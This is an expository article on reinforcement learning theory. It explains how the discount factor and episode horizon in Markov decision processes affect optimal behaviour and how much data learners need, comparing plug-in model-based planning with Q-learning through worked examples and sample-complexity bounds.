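# Horizon, Discounting and the Amount of Data Needed to Learn in Markov Decision Processes

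## The Markov decision process: value, discount and horizon

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts to earn reward. At each step the agent observes the current state of its surroundings and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, which usually depends partly on chance. The model grew out of operations research in the 1950s, and people now use it in economics, ecology and medicine for problems where each decision affects the options available later. It is also the standard model in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that studies how agents can learn good behaviour from experience when they don't initially know how their surroundings work.

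An MDP must specify how much future rewards count, either with a discount factor, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay, or with an episode length, after which the task stops. Either number sets a horizon, which affects both which behaviour is best and how much data a learner needs to find it.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2025) gives two examples. For a robot, the state might be its position, an action might be a command to move forward at one metre per second, and the reward might be positive when the robot picks up the right object and negative when it breaks it. For a medical system, the environment is the patient, the state is a set of vital signs, the action is a dose of antibiotic, and the reward is perhaps +10 if the infection has subsided by the next day.

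A finite MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$, which theorists usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include any information from the past that would help predict them. A moving robot's position alone does not determine where it will be next, for instance, but its position and velocity together might.

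A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. In a finite discounted MDP, some policy that assigns one fixed action to each state is optimal from every starting state, even among policies that randomise or depend on the time step or the whole past.

### Value and the Bellman equations

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected total future reward when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, it is

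$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots \mid s_0=s\right].$$

The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total when the first action is $a$ and later actions follow $\pi$. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

Take the first reward out of the sum, and what remains is $\gamma$ times $(r_1+\gamma r_2+\cdots)$, i.e. the discounted total for an agent that starts one step later. By the Markov assumption, the expected size of that total depends only on the state the agent has reached, so it equals $V^\pi(s_1)$. Averaging over the places where the first action might lead gives the Bellman equations, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

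$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s'),\qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

For a fixed policy these are linear equations, and a computer can solve them directly if it has $P$ and $r$. An optimal agent also takes the best action at the next state, so the optimal action values $Q^*$ satisfy the same equation with a maximum in place of the average over $\pi$:

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

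An agent that has $Q^*$ needs no further planning. It picks the action with the largest entry in each state.

In an episodic task with episode length $H$ the sum stops by itself and needs no discount. Value now depends on the step $h$ as well as on the state, because an agent with one step left has less to gain than an agent with fifty. Set the value after the end to zero, $V^*_{H+1}=0$, and work backwards from $h=H$ to $h=1$:

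$$Q^*_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*_{h+1}(s'),\qquad V^*_h(s)=\max_a Q^*_h(s,a).$$

After $H$ rounds the answer is exact. The best action in a given state may change as the deadline approaches.

The subscript on $P_h$ means that the transition probabilities can depend on the step $h$, which affects how much data a learner needs. An episodic MDP is time-homogeneous if these probabilities are the same at every step. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, let them differ from step to step in their episodic chapters, so a learner has $H$ separate sets of probabilities to estimate instead of one. Data requirements for the two kinds of task therefore can't be compared directly.

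### Three ways to read the discount

In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore say that the discount factor $\gamma$ can be interpreted as an interest rate, a probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick.

Read as an interest rate, $\gamma$ expresses a preference for early reward. A reward of 1 that arrives $t$ steps from now is worth $\gamma^t$ today. Other weights are possible (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) allows any non-negative weights with a finite sum), but geometric weights keep the ranking of plans the same as time passes. When the agent takes a step and counts time from the new present, every remaining weight grows by the same factor $1/\gamma$, so the agent never has reason to drop a plan merely because time has passed.

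Suppose instead that the agent is indifferent to delay, but the task ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step, whatever the agent does. The chance that the task is still running at step $t$ is $\gamma^t$, so the expected total undiscounted reward equals the expected discounted sum. At $\gamma=0.99$ the task lasts 100 steps on average. A patient's risk of death doesn't fit this model because it depends on the treatment, so it belongs in the transition probabilities and not in $\gamma$.

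The mathematical trick is contraction. Start with any table of guesses $Q_0$ and apply the right-hand side of the optimality equation to every entry, over and over. This is value iteration, and one pass over the table is a sweep. Now take two tables whose entries differ by at most $d$. The rewards are the same for both and cancel. Maximising over the next action cannot push the tables further than $d$ apart, and neither can averaging over next states. Multiplying by $\gamma$ then leaves a gap of at most $\gamma d$. Since $Q^*$ is the one table that the update leaves unchanged, every sweep shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size:

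$$\max_{s,a}|Q_k(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)|\;\le\;\gamma^k\max_{s,a}|Q_0(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)|.$$

Value iteration is guaranteed to cut the error a hundredfold once $\gamma^k$ falls to 0.01, which takes $k=\ln 100/\ln(1/\gamma)$ sweeps. That is about 44 sweeps at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 458 at $\gamma=0.99$. The number of states does not affect this count, but more states make each sweep slower. At $\gamma=1$ the guarantee no longer holds, and the sum of rewards in an endless task may be infinite. The sweeps use computing time but no data, since value iteration takes $P$ as given.

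If $\gamma$ represents an interest rate or a survival probability, it is part of the task, and a designer who lowers it is solving a different problem. If $\gamma$ only serves to stabilize the updates, the task does not determine whether it should be 0.99 or 0.95, and the designer can use whichever value produces the better policy.

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ has now appeared as the largest possible value, as the average lifetime and, up to a logarithm, as the number of sweeps. It is the discount horizon, a rough measure of how many steps ahead matter. At $\gamma=0.99$, rewards 100 or more steps ahead still carry 37% of the total weight, and it takes about 458 steps to cover 99% of it. This is the same 458 as before, because value iteration that starts from zero looks one step further ahead with each sweep. Many researchers, including Chen and colleagues, call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective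 horizon. But *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses that name for a different measure, designed mainly for undiscounted tasks of fixed length, so "discount horizon" is the safer term.

### A small reward now or a larger one later

Suppose an agent must choose once between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 immediately, and action B gives a reward of 2 four steps later. There are no other rewards. A is worth 1 at any discount, while B is worth $2\gamma^4$, so B is better only when $\gamma^4>1/2$, which means $\gamma$ above about 0.841. At $\gamma=0.8$, B is worth 0.82 and the agent should take A. At 0.9 B is worth 1.31, and at 0.99 it is worth 1.92. If the task uses an episode length $H$ instead of a discount, B's value jumps from 0 to 2 at $H=5$, because its reward arrives on the fifth step. A is therefore best for every $H$ up to 4, and B is best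 from $H=5$ on.

Now suppose that the task specifies $\gamma=0.99$, but a programmer runs the planning algorithm at 0.8. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, keep these two numbers apart. The evaluation discount $\gamma_e$ belongs to the problem and determines how a policy scores. The guidance discount $\gamma$ is a setting of the algorithm that computes the policy, and it may be lower. Jiang and colleagues measure the result by the planning loss, which compares the truly optimal policy with the one that the algorithm computed, scores both in the true MDP at the evaluation discount, and takes the largest gap over all states:

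$$\text{planning loss}=\max_s\left|V^{\pi^*}_{\gamma_e}(s)-V^{\hat\pi_\gamma}_{\gamma_e}(s)\right|.$$

Planning with a guidance discount of 0.8 picks A, and the loss is $1.92-1=0.92$. Planning with 0.85 picks B, and the loss is zero, even though 0.85 is far below 0.99. When the model is accurate, lowering the guidance discount causes no loss unless it changes a decision.

A third objective does away with both $\gamma$ and $H$. An agent that runs for ever can aim for the highest average reward per step, the limit of $\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\cdots+r_{T-1}\right]$ as $T$ grows. For the choice between A and B this criterion is useless, because a single payment of 1 or 2 vanishes in an endless average. If the same choice comes round again on the step after each payment, the criterion does give an answer, and the answer is A: one unit per step against two units every five steps. (A then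 also wins at every discount. The 0.841 threshold holds only for a choice that comes once.)

Kaelbling and colleagues constructed a small task in which each of the three objectives has a different best branch. The first branch leads quickly to a reward of 2 per step, the second more slowly to 10 per step, and the third more slowly still to 11 per step. Over five undiscounted steps the branches yield 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. At $\gamma=0.9$ they yield 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly best. The third is best under the average-reward criterion. The discounted result is sensitive to $\gamma$. These figures imply that the rewards of 11 start just one step later than the rewards of 10, so the third branch overtakes the second once $\gamma$ exceeds 10/11, or about 0.909.

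Average reward needs some conditions of its own. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, assume that under every policy the influence of the starting state dies away at a geometric rate, which makes the long-run average the same from every start. A bad start still costs something. Alongside the best average $\rho^*$ there is a relative value $h(s)$ for each state, which satisfies

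$$\rho^*+h(s)=\max_a\left(r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\right).$$

The span is the gap between the largest and the smallest $h$. It measures how much less total reward the worst starting state yields than the best one. In endless tasks, its role is similar to that of the discount horizon in discounted tasks.

### Learning from transitions

A learner does not know the transition probabilities, so it must learn from data, and the difficulty depends on how it can get that data. Chen and colleagues treat three settings. With a generative model, the learner can pick any state and action, and a simulator returns a new random next state. In online learning, the agent acts one step at a time and must reach the states it wants to learn about through its own actions. In offline learning, it has only a fixed dataset that someone else recorded.

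With a generative model, a learner can immediately query the state just before B's reward. An online learner has to choose B and wait, and if some actions along the way led elsewhere, it would have to avoid those too. In one such environment, described by Kaelbling and colleagues, random exploration takes on the order of $2^n$ steps to reach the goal for the first time, where $n$ is the size of the problem, while a learner that assumes every untried action leads straight to the goal takes on the order of $n^2$. An offline learner whose dataset contains no instance of B cannot find out about the reward of 2, however often the dataset repeats A.

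A learner can use transitions in two broad ways. A model-based method estimates the transition probabilities and plans with the estimate. A model-free method learns values or a policy without storing such an estimate. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and an agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$ four times, receiving no immediate reward and landing in states $x$, $x$, $y$ and $x$, in that order. Its current estimate of the best value is 10 from $x$ and 2 from $y$.

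The plug-in method, the plainest of the model-based ones, counts. Three landings out of four were in $x$, so $\hat P(x\mid s,a)=3/4$ and $\hat P(y\mid s,a)=1/4$, and these fractions go into the Bellman equation in place of the true probabilities:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=0+0.9\left(\tfrac34\cdot 10+\tfrac14\cdot 2\right)=7.2.$$

Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, keeps only a table of action values and adjusts one entry after each transition, with a step size $\alpha$:

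$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right).$$

The entry starts at zero and $\alpha=1/2$, so the first landing in $x$ moves it to 4.5, halfway to its target of $0+0.9\cdot 10=9$. The other three transitions take it to 6.75, 4.275 and 6.64. The target includes a value estimate, and updating towards such a target is called bootstrapping. All temporal-difference learning methods, including Q-learning, work this way.

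The gap between 7.2 and 6.64 comes from the choice of step sizes. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, Q-learning would average the four targets and also arrive at 7.2. The two approaches differ when the values of $x$ and $y$ are still changing, as they are in any real run. If $x$ later turns out to be worth 5, the plug-in method can recompute the sum from its stored counts. Q-learning has already mixed the old target into its entry, so it has to visit $s$ and try $a$ again unless it keeps past transitions for replay. The counts can also be reused when the horizon changes, because they work for any $\gamma$, whereas a table of action values works for only one. But Q-learning uses less memory, since it stores one number for each state and action, while a full model needs one for each combination of state, action and next state.

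Kaelbling and colleagues give an example from a grid maze with 3,277 states. Q-learning took 531,000 steps to converge. Dyna, which learns a model and uses it for extra updates after every real step, took 62,000. Prioritized sweeping, which directs the extra updates to states whose successors' values have just changed, took 28,000. Both model-based methods used more computation, with about 3.1 million value updates for Dyna and 1.0 million for prioritized sweeping, compared with 531,000 for Q-learning. However, the maze favours methods that learn a model, because its moves are deterministic and a single try reveals a transition exactly.

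Theorists mostly measure the speed of learning in one of two ways. One is sample complexity, the number of transitions or episodes that suffices to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal with probability at least $1-\delta$. An episode contains $H$ transitions, so a sample complexity figure is ambiguous unless its unit is stated. How strict a given $\varepsilon$ is depends on the range of possible values. Coming within 1 of optimal is a strict requirement at $\gamma=0.99$, where values can reach 100, but a lax one at $\gamma=0.5$, where they can reach only 2.

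Regret is the total reward lost while learning, compared with an optimal policy. If the choice between A and B comes in undiscounted five-step episodes, A earns 1 and B earns 2, so a learner that picks A in 30 of 100 episodes has a regret of 30. Sample complexity ignores these losses, so a learner can take terrible actions throughout training and still have an excellent sample complexity. This is acceptable in a simulator but less so in a hospital, where the actions affect patients.

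### Three meanings of generalisation

Researchers use "generalisation" to mean at least three things: performing well after limited training data, carrying estimates across states, and moving an agent from a simulator to a real world that contains things the simulator lacked. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) mentions all three on its first page, but its results are mostly about limited data. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

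When data is limited, the learner has to estimate the true MDP from a finite sample. Even if it has visited every state that matters, its estimates are off by chance. In the four-transition example, the estimated probability of reaching $x$ was 3/4. If the true probability is 0.6 and the values of $x$ and $y$ are right, the action is worth 6.12, so the plug-in estimate of 7.2 is too high. More transitions from the same MDP will close this gap.

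A table cannot generalise from visited to unvisited states, because an entry that no transition updates keeps its starting value, whatever the discount. Function approximation represents values, policies or models with a parametric function, such as a neural network, so that data from some states informs the estimates for others. Kaelbling and colleagues justify this by arguing that similar states in a large, smooth state space should have similar values. How far this holds plausibly depends on the horizon. For example, two neighbouring positions on opposite sides of a wall may look alike and give the same immediate reward, so a short-sighted agent can safely treat them as one. But if the goal lies on one side of the wall, their long-run values can be very different.

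Finally, an agent may move from its training environments to new ones, such as an unseen level of a game or a physical robot instead of a simulated one. The agent then faces a different MDP. More data from the old MDP will not fix this on its own, because it improves the agent's estimates of transition probabilities that are wrong for the new one.

### Why a longer horizon may take more data

A planner with a guidance discount of 0.8 cannot prefer B to A, however good its data. A longer horizon can therefore produce better behaviour, but it also lets more error accumulate. Chen and colleagues show that if two MDPs differ only in their rewards, by at most $\varepsilon$ for any state and action, then the value of any policy differs between them by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. An error of 0.01 per step can thus add up to 0.1 at $\gamma=0.9$ and to 1 at $\gamma=0.99$, which is more than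 the gap of 0.92 between B and A.

Acting on wrong values can multiply the error again. If every entry of a table is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$, the policy that picks the largest entry in each state can fall short of optimal by as much as $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, as Belomestny and colleagues note, because the agent may make a slightly wrong choice at every step and about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps count. Errors in the transition probabilities build up over the horizon too, so the amount of data that suffices for a given accuracy grows with the discount horizon.

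All of this describes the worst case. An error that affects both actions equally cancels out when they are compared. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that in value iteration the greedy policy is often optimal long before the values have converged, which suggests that good decisions may need much less accuracy than good value estimates. The questions are therefore how much extra data a longer horizon requires, in which kinds of problem, and whether a learner with little data should plan with a guidance discount below its evaluation discount. Jiang and colleagues found that doing so can produce a better policy.

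## Proofs for finite problems: how data needs grow with the discount

A finite MDP with a generative model best isolates the effect of a longer horizon on the amount of data needed, because the learner doesn't have to explore. The MDP has $S$ states, $A$ actions and known rewards between 0 and 1. The learner draws $N$ random next states for each state-action pair, or $NSA$ transitions in total. The plug-in method then plans using the observed frequencies as transition probabilities. The question is how large $N$ must be for the resulting policy to be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal from every state, and how that number grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

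### From transition errors to value errors

For one pair of state and action, add up the absolute errors in the estimated next-state probabilities and call the sum $e$. If the true probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40 and the estimates are 0.75 and 0.25, then $e=0.30$. Now fix a policy $\pi$, and let $\hat V^\pi$ be its value in the estimated MDP. Subtracting the true Bellman equation from the estimated one gives

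$$\hat V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}\left[\hat P_\pi(s'\mid s)-P_\pi(s'\mid s)\right]V^\pi(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P_\pi(s'\mid s)\left[\hat V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s')\right],$$

where $P_\pi$ and $\hat P_\pi$ are the true and estimated transition probabilities under $\pi$. The first term is the cost of mispredicting the next state once. No value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this cost is at most $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$ if $e$ is the worst error in any row. The second term is the value error that the agent inherits from the next state. If $D$ is the largest value error anywhere, then $D\le\gamma e/(1-\gamma)+\gamma D$, and therefore

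$$D\le\frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This bound has one more factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ than the bound for an error in the rewards, because landing in the wrong state can lose all future reward, and this can happen at every step. With $e=0.001$, the bound is 0.09 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 9.9 at $\gamma=0.99$.

The learner doesn't need to make $e$ small. A row of the transition table may contain $S$ unknown probabilities, but the Bellman equation uses only one number computed from them, the average value of the next state. For a fixed value function, $N$ samples estimate this average to within roughly $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt N)$, however many possible next states there are. The plug-in method can therefore work with far too little data to learn the model accurately. Chen and colleagues point out that evaluating one policy at a moderate horizon and accuracy takes on the order of $S$ samples, up to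 logarithmic factors, although its transition matrix has on the order of $S^2$ unknown entries.

The inherited errors multiply the one-step error by another $1/(1-\gamma)$, which makes the value error about $1/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt N)$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $N$ gives a total of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

transitions, up to constants and logarithms. This is the simplest analysis, and it overcharges by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

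### One self-looping state

To see where the extra factor comes from, consider an MDP that Chen and colleagues use, with two states and a single action. The first state pays 1 per step. With probability $p$ the agent stays there, and otherwise it drops into the second state, which pays nothing for ever. The Bellman equation for the first state is $V=1+\gamma pV$, so

$$V=\frac{1}{1-\gamma p}.$$

The learner knows everything except $p$. It draws $N$ samples, counts how often the agent stayed, and puts the observed fraction into the formula. The observed fraction has variance $p(1-p)/N$, and a small error in $p$ changes $V$ by that error times the slope

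$$\frac{dV}{dp}=\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma p)^2}.$$

Chen and colleagues set $p=(4\gamma-1)/(3\gamma)$. This makes $1-\gamma p=\tfrac43(1-\gamma)$, so the value is $\tfrac34$ of the largest possible one and the slope is of order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. It also makes $1-p=(1-\gamma)/(3\gamma)$, so the agent rarely leaves, and the variance of a single sample is only of order $1-\gamma$. For the estimate of $V$ to have a standard error of $\varepsilon$, the learner needs

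$$N\approx\frac{(\text{slope})^2\,p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}=\frac{9(4\gamma-1)}{256\,(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

The squared slope grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ and the variance shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$, so the number of samples needed grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. At $\gamma=0.9$, $p=0.963$, $V=7.5$ and the slope is about 51, so a standard error of 1 requires about 91 samples. At $\gamma=0.99$, the slope is about 5,570 and the same standard error requires about 104,000 samples.

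The simple analysis did not capture this because it assumed that the value of the sampled next state varies as much as its range allows. For values between 0 and 100, the standard deviation can be as high as 50. But in the self-looping state at $\gamma=0.99$, the next state is worth 75 on more than 99.6% of draws and 0 on the rest, so the standard deviation is only 4.3.

The number of samples needed depends strongly on $p$. If the agent stays with probability 1/2, the slope never exceeds 4, and a standard error of 1 takes about two samples at $\gamma=0.9$ and about four at 0.99. The horizon makes almost no difference here because the agent leaves long before the discounting matters. At $p=1$ there is nothing random to estimate. Estimation needs the most samples between these two values, when the chance of leaving is about $1-\gamma$ and the agent typically stays for about as long as the discount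 horizon. The cubic growth in $1/(1-\gamma)$ therefore describes the worst MDP, and many MDPs need far fewer samples.

### Why the third power is always enough

No MDP can have next-state values that vary by the full amount at every step, so none needs the fourth power. The discounted total lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, which limits the variance that all the steps together can contribute. If one transition determines most of the agent's future, later transitions can affect it less.

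To make this precise, let $\sigma^2(s)$ be the variance of the next state's value when the agent acts in $s$, i.e. the average of $V(s')^2$ minus the square of the average of $V(s')$. By the Bellman equation, the average of $V(s')$ is $(V(s)-r)/\gamma$. Substitute this in and add up the variances along a trajectory with weights $\gamma^t$. The squared values from one step then cancel against those from the next, apart from a leftover that only lowers the sum. What remains is a sum of products of a value and a reward, which gives

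$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\sigma^2(s_t)\right]\le\frac{2}{\gamma^2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The simple analysis allowed this sum to be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. The value error is about $1/\sqrt N$ times the discounted sum of the standard deviations $\sigma(s_t)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that sum is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{2}{\gamma^2(1-\gamma)^2}}=\frac{\sqrt2}{\gamma\,(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}.$$

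So the error is of order $1/\sqrt{(1-\gamma)^3N}$, and the plug-in method needs only about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ transitions. (The same holds in episodic tasks with $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$, although transition probabilities that change at every step add another factor of $H$.)

No algorithm can improve on the cube in the worst case. Chen and colleagues prove this with two copies of the self-looping state that differ slightly in $p$. Take $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$. In one copy the agent leaves with probability 0.00337 and the state is worth 75. In the other it leaves with probability 0.00300 and the state is worth about 77.1. The values are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so an estimate within 1 of the true value is enough to tell which copy produced the data. But the standard error of the estimated leaving rate doesn't shrink to the difference between the two rates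 until about 25,000 draws. With 3,000 draws or fewer, every estimator has more than a 10% chance of missing by more than 1 in at least one of the copies.

The amount of data needed depends on the number of states and actions when the learner faces many such loops at once, one of which may contain a slightly better action. The learner must then sample every state-action pair well enough to avoid mistaking an ordinary action for the better one. Random error could cause this mistake at any of the $SA$ pairs, which is why the amount of data needed includes a factor of $\log(SA)$.

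### Planning with the data that chose the policy

The variance argument above applies to a policy fixed before the data are collected. The plug-in method uses the data to choose its policy, and a policy may look best in the estimated model partly because of lucky samples. The loss has two parts: how far the optimal policy's estimated value falls below its true value, and how far the chosen policy's estimated value exceeds its true value. Only the second part raises a new difficulty, because the estimated values and the estimated probabilities come from the same samples, and the standard inequalities for averages need the two to be independent.

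This dependence hardly matters when there is plenty of data. Azar and colleagues relied on this in 2013 to prove the cubic rate for the plug-in method, so their proof required at least about $S^2A/(1-\gamma)^2$ transitions and covered only small $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 states and $\gamma=0.99$, where values can reach 100, it covered $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.1. Sidford and colleagues raised this limit to 1 in 2018 with a different algorithm, and Agarwal and colleagues raised it to 10 in 2020 for the plug-in method. Later in 2020, Gen Li and colleagues covered the full range up to 100, although they had to add small random perturbations to the rewards before planning. A larger $\varepsilon$ requires less data, so these extensions apply to learners with smaller datasets. When $\varepsilon$ is near 100, the requirement is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ samples per state-action pair, and Chen and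 colleagues note that with fewer than this no method can be sure of doing better than a random guess.

Agarwal and colleagues introduced the main technique. To study the samples from state $s$, they build a copy of the estimated MDP in which $s$ can't be left and has a fixed total value $u$. The values in this copy don't depend on the samples from $s$, so the standard inequalities apply to them. If $u$ equals the estimated optimal value of $s$, the copy has the same values as the original. But that estimate depends on the samples from $s$, so the proof has to cover a grid of possible $u$. A finer grid requires more inequalities to hold at once, which adds logarithms of $1/\varepsilon$ or $1/(1-\gamma)$ to the result.

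Zurek and Chen (2026) removed the need for a grid in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*. (This is Yudong Chen, not Yuxin Chen, the monograph's first author.) For each $u$ they measure the Bellman residual at $s$, which is how far $u$ is from satisfying the Bellman equation there. Raising $u$ by 1 raises the value of every other state by at most 1, and discounting shrinks that effect on its way back to $s$, so the residual always increases with $u$. The proof therefore needs only two trial values of $u$, one on either side of the correct value. The residual they want to control lies between the residuals at those two values, so two inequalities replace the thousands that a fine grid would need.

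Their result is that the plug-in method, with no perturbation of the rewards, finds an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy with probability at least $1-\delta$ from

$$SA\left\lceil\frac{37^2\log(16SA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

transitions, for every $\varepsilon$ up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. It holds for any policy that is close enough to optimal in the estimated MDP, so it doesn't matter which planning algorithm the learner runs. Removing the logarithm of the horizon sounds like housekeeping, but it matters for average-reward tasks, where the usual proofs let the discount horizon grow along with the dataset.

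Zurek and Chen also prove a lower bound of the same form, $SA\log(SA/\delta)/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ up to constants, for learners that decide in advance how many samples to draw from each state-action pair. This settles the rate for non-adaptive sampling, but the constants in the two bounds differ greatly. For $SA=1{,}000$, $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the lower bound is about 112 samples per pair and the upper bound is about 17 billion. The theorems therefore show very precisely how the requirement scales with the horizon, but they are almost no help in deciding how many samples to collect for a particular problem.

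### The gaps in an older lower bound

Zurek and Chen found two gaps in the proof of a lower bound that researchers had believed for more than a decade had been proved. Azar and colleagues stated the bound in 2013 for estimating $Q^*$, with the same $\log(SA/\delta)$ factor. It was meant to cover adaptive learners, which may choose each query based on earlier answers.

The first gap is an assumption that an estimator loses nothing by using only samples from the pair whose value it is estimating. In the MDPs that Azar and colleagues built, several pairs share an unknown parameter, so a sample from one pair carries information about others. The second gap is that the proof treats the estimation errors at different pairs as independent once the number of samples from each pair is known. This can fail for an adaptive learner, because the number of samples it takes from one pair may depend on the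 samples it drew from another.

Neither gap undermines the cubic dependence on the horizon. The proof by Chen and colleagues uses a different method and a fixed number of samples per pair, so it avoids both problems. Zurek and Chen also cite a 2020 lower bound by Feng and colleagues that applies to adaptive learners and is also cubic, but has $\log(1/\delta)$ in place of $\log(SA/\delta)$. It is still unknown whether an adaptive learner can avoid the $\log(SA)$ term, for instance by dropping clearly bad actions early. With 1,000 pairs and $\delta=0.05$, the two logarithms are about 9.9 and 3.0, so the bounds differ by a factor of roughly three, which does not depend on the horizon.

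### Why Q-learning needs the fourth power

Q-learning can also use a generative model. In the synchronous version, each iteration draws one new sample for every state-action pair and updates the whole table, so $T$ iterations use $SAT$ transitions. The amount of data needed depends heavily on the step sizes. A step size of $1/t$ at iteration $t$, which averages all past targets equally, requires impractically many iterations at long horizons. Consider a state that always returns to itself with reward 1. Each update multiplies the error by $1-(1-\gamma)/t$, so after $t$ iterations the error has shrunk by a factor of only about $t^{\,1-\gamma}$. Halving it takes about $2^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ iterations, which is about a thousand at $\gamma=0.9$ and about $10^{30}$ at $\gamma=0.99$. The error shrinks this slowly because the average still includes many old targets, computed when the estimates were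 close to zero.

Step sizes of the form $1/(1+(1-\gamma)t)$ forget old targets faster and avoid this problem. With these, the best proof until 2021 gave a fifth power of the discount horizon. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, reduced this to

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithms, and then proved that the fourth power is really there. Their theorem covers constant step sizes as well as the rescaled ones. Starting from a table of zeros, and once $T$ is at least of order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, there is an MDP with four states and at most two actions per state in which the mean squared error of some state's value is at least of order

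$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^4\,T\log^2T}.$$

The cause is the maximum in the Q-learning target. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 75, and the learner's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 70 or 80. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is 80 three times out of four, so it averages 77.5. The maximum of noisy estimates is therefore too high on average, and Q-learning then bootstraps from it.

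Li and colleagues build this into the self-looping state, with the same $p$ as before, by giving the agent two identical actions there. The choice makes no difference to the reward, so any harm comes from the learner's own arithmetic. A rough calculation with a constant step size $\eta$ reproduces the exponent:

- Each target contains a random next-state value with variance of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. The two estimates therefore drift apart by about $\sqrt{\eta/(1-\gamma)}$, and the maximum exceeds their average by a fixed fraction of that gap.
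- The excess goes into the next target, which raises both estimates, which raises the next target again. In the self-looping state this feedback multiplies the excess by $1/(1-\gamma p)$, or 75 at $\gamma=0.99$. The final bias is of order $\sqrt\eta/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$.
- A smaller $\eta$ reduces the bias but slows down learning. To forget its starting values within $T$ iterations, the learner needs $\eta$ to be at least of order $1/((1-\gamma)T)$.

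Putting the smallest allowed $\eta$ into the bias gives an error of order $1/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T)$, so the $T$ needed for a fixed error grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^4$. At $\gamma=0.99$, keeping the bias below 1 requires a step size of about 0.00006, and the effect of the starting values then takes roughly 5 million iterations to fade. The plug-in method reached a standard error of 1 in the same kind of state with about 104,000 samples.

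If the second action is removed, the bias disappears. The remaining noise can be positive or negative, so it partly cancels as it goes round the loop, and the same calculation gives an error of order $1/((1-\gamma)^{3/2}\sqrt T)$, which is the cubic rate. Li and colleagues prove that temporal-difference learning, which is what Q-learning becomes when there is only one action, achieves this rate. So bootstrapping and the lack of a model don't by themselves cause the extra factor. Chen and colleagues find the same asymmetry within Q-learning, where the guarantee against underestimation has the cubic rate and only the guarantee against overestimation has the fourth power.

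The fourth power also appears in a more realistic setting, where the data come from one long trajectory under a fixed policy and Q-learning updates only the state-action pair it has just visited. Li and colleagues' bound for this case replaces $SA$ with $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the fraction of time the agent spends at the least visited pair. If the agent tries some action in some state only once in 10,000 steps, this factor is at least 10,000, however often it visits the other pairs. The bound also includes a term for the time the trajectory takes to become nearly independent of its starting point, but this term barely depends on $\varepsilon$.

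### Repairing Q-learning, and the memory question

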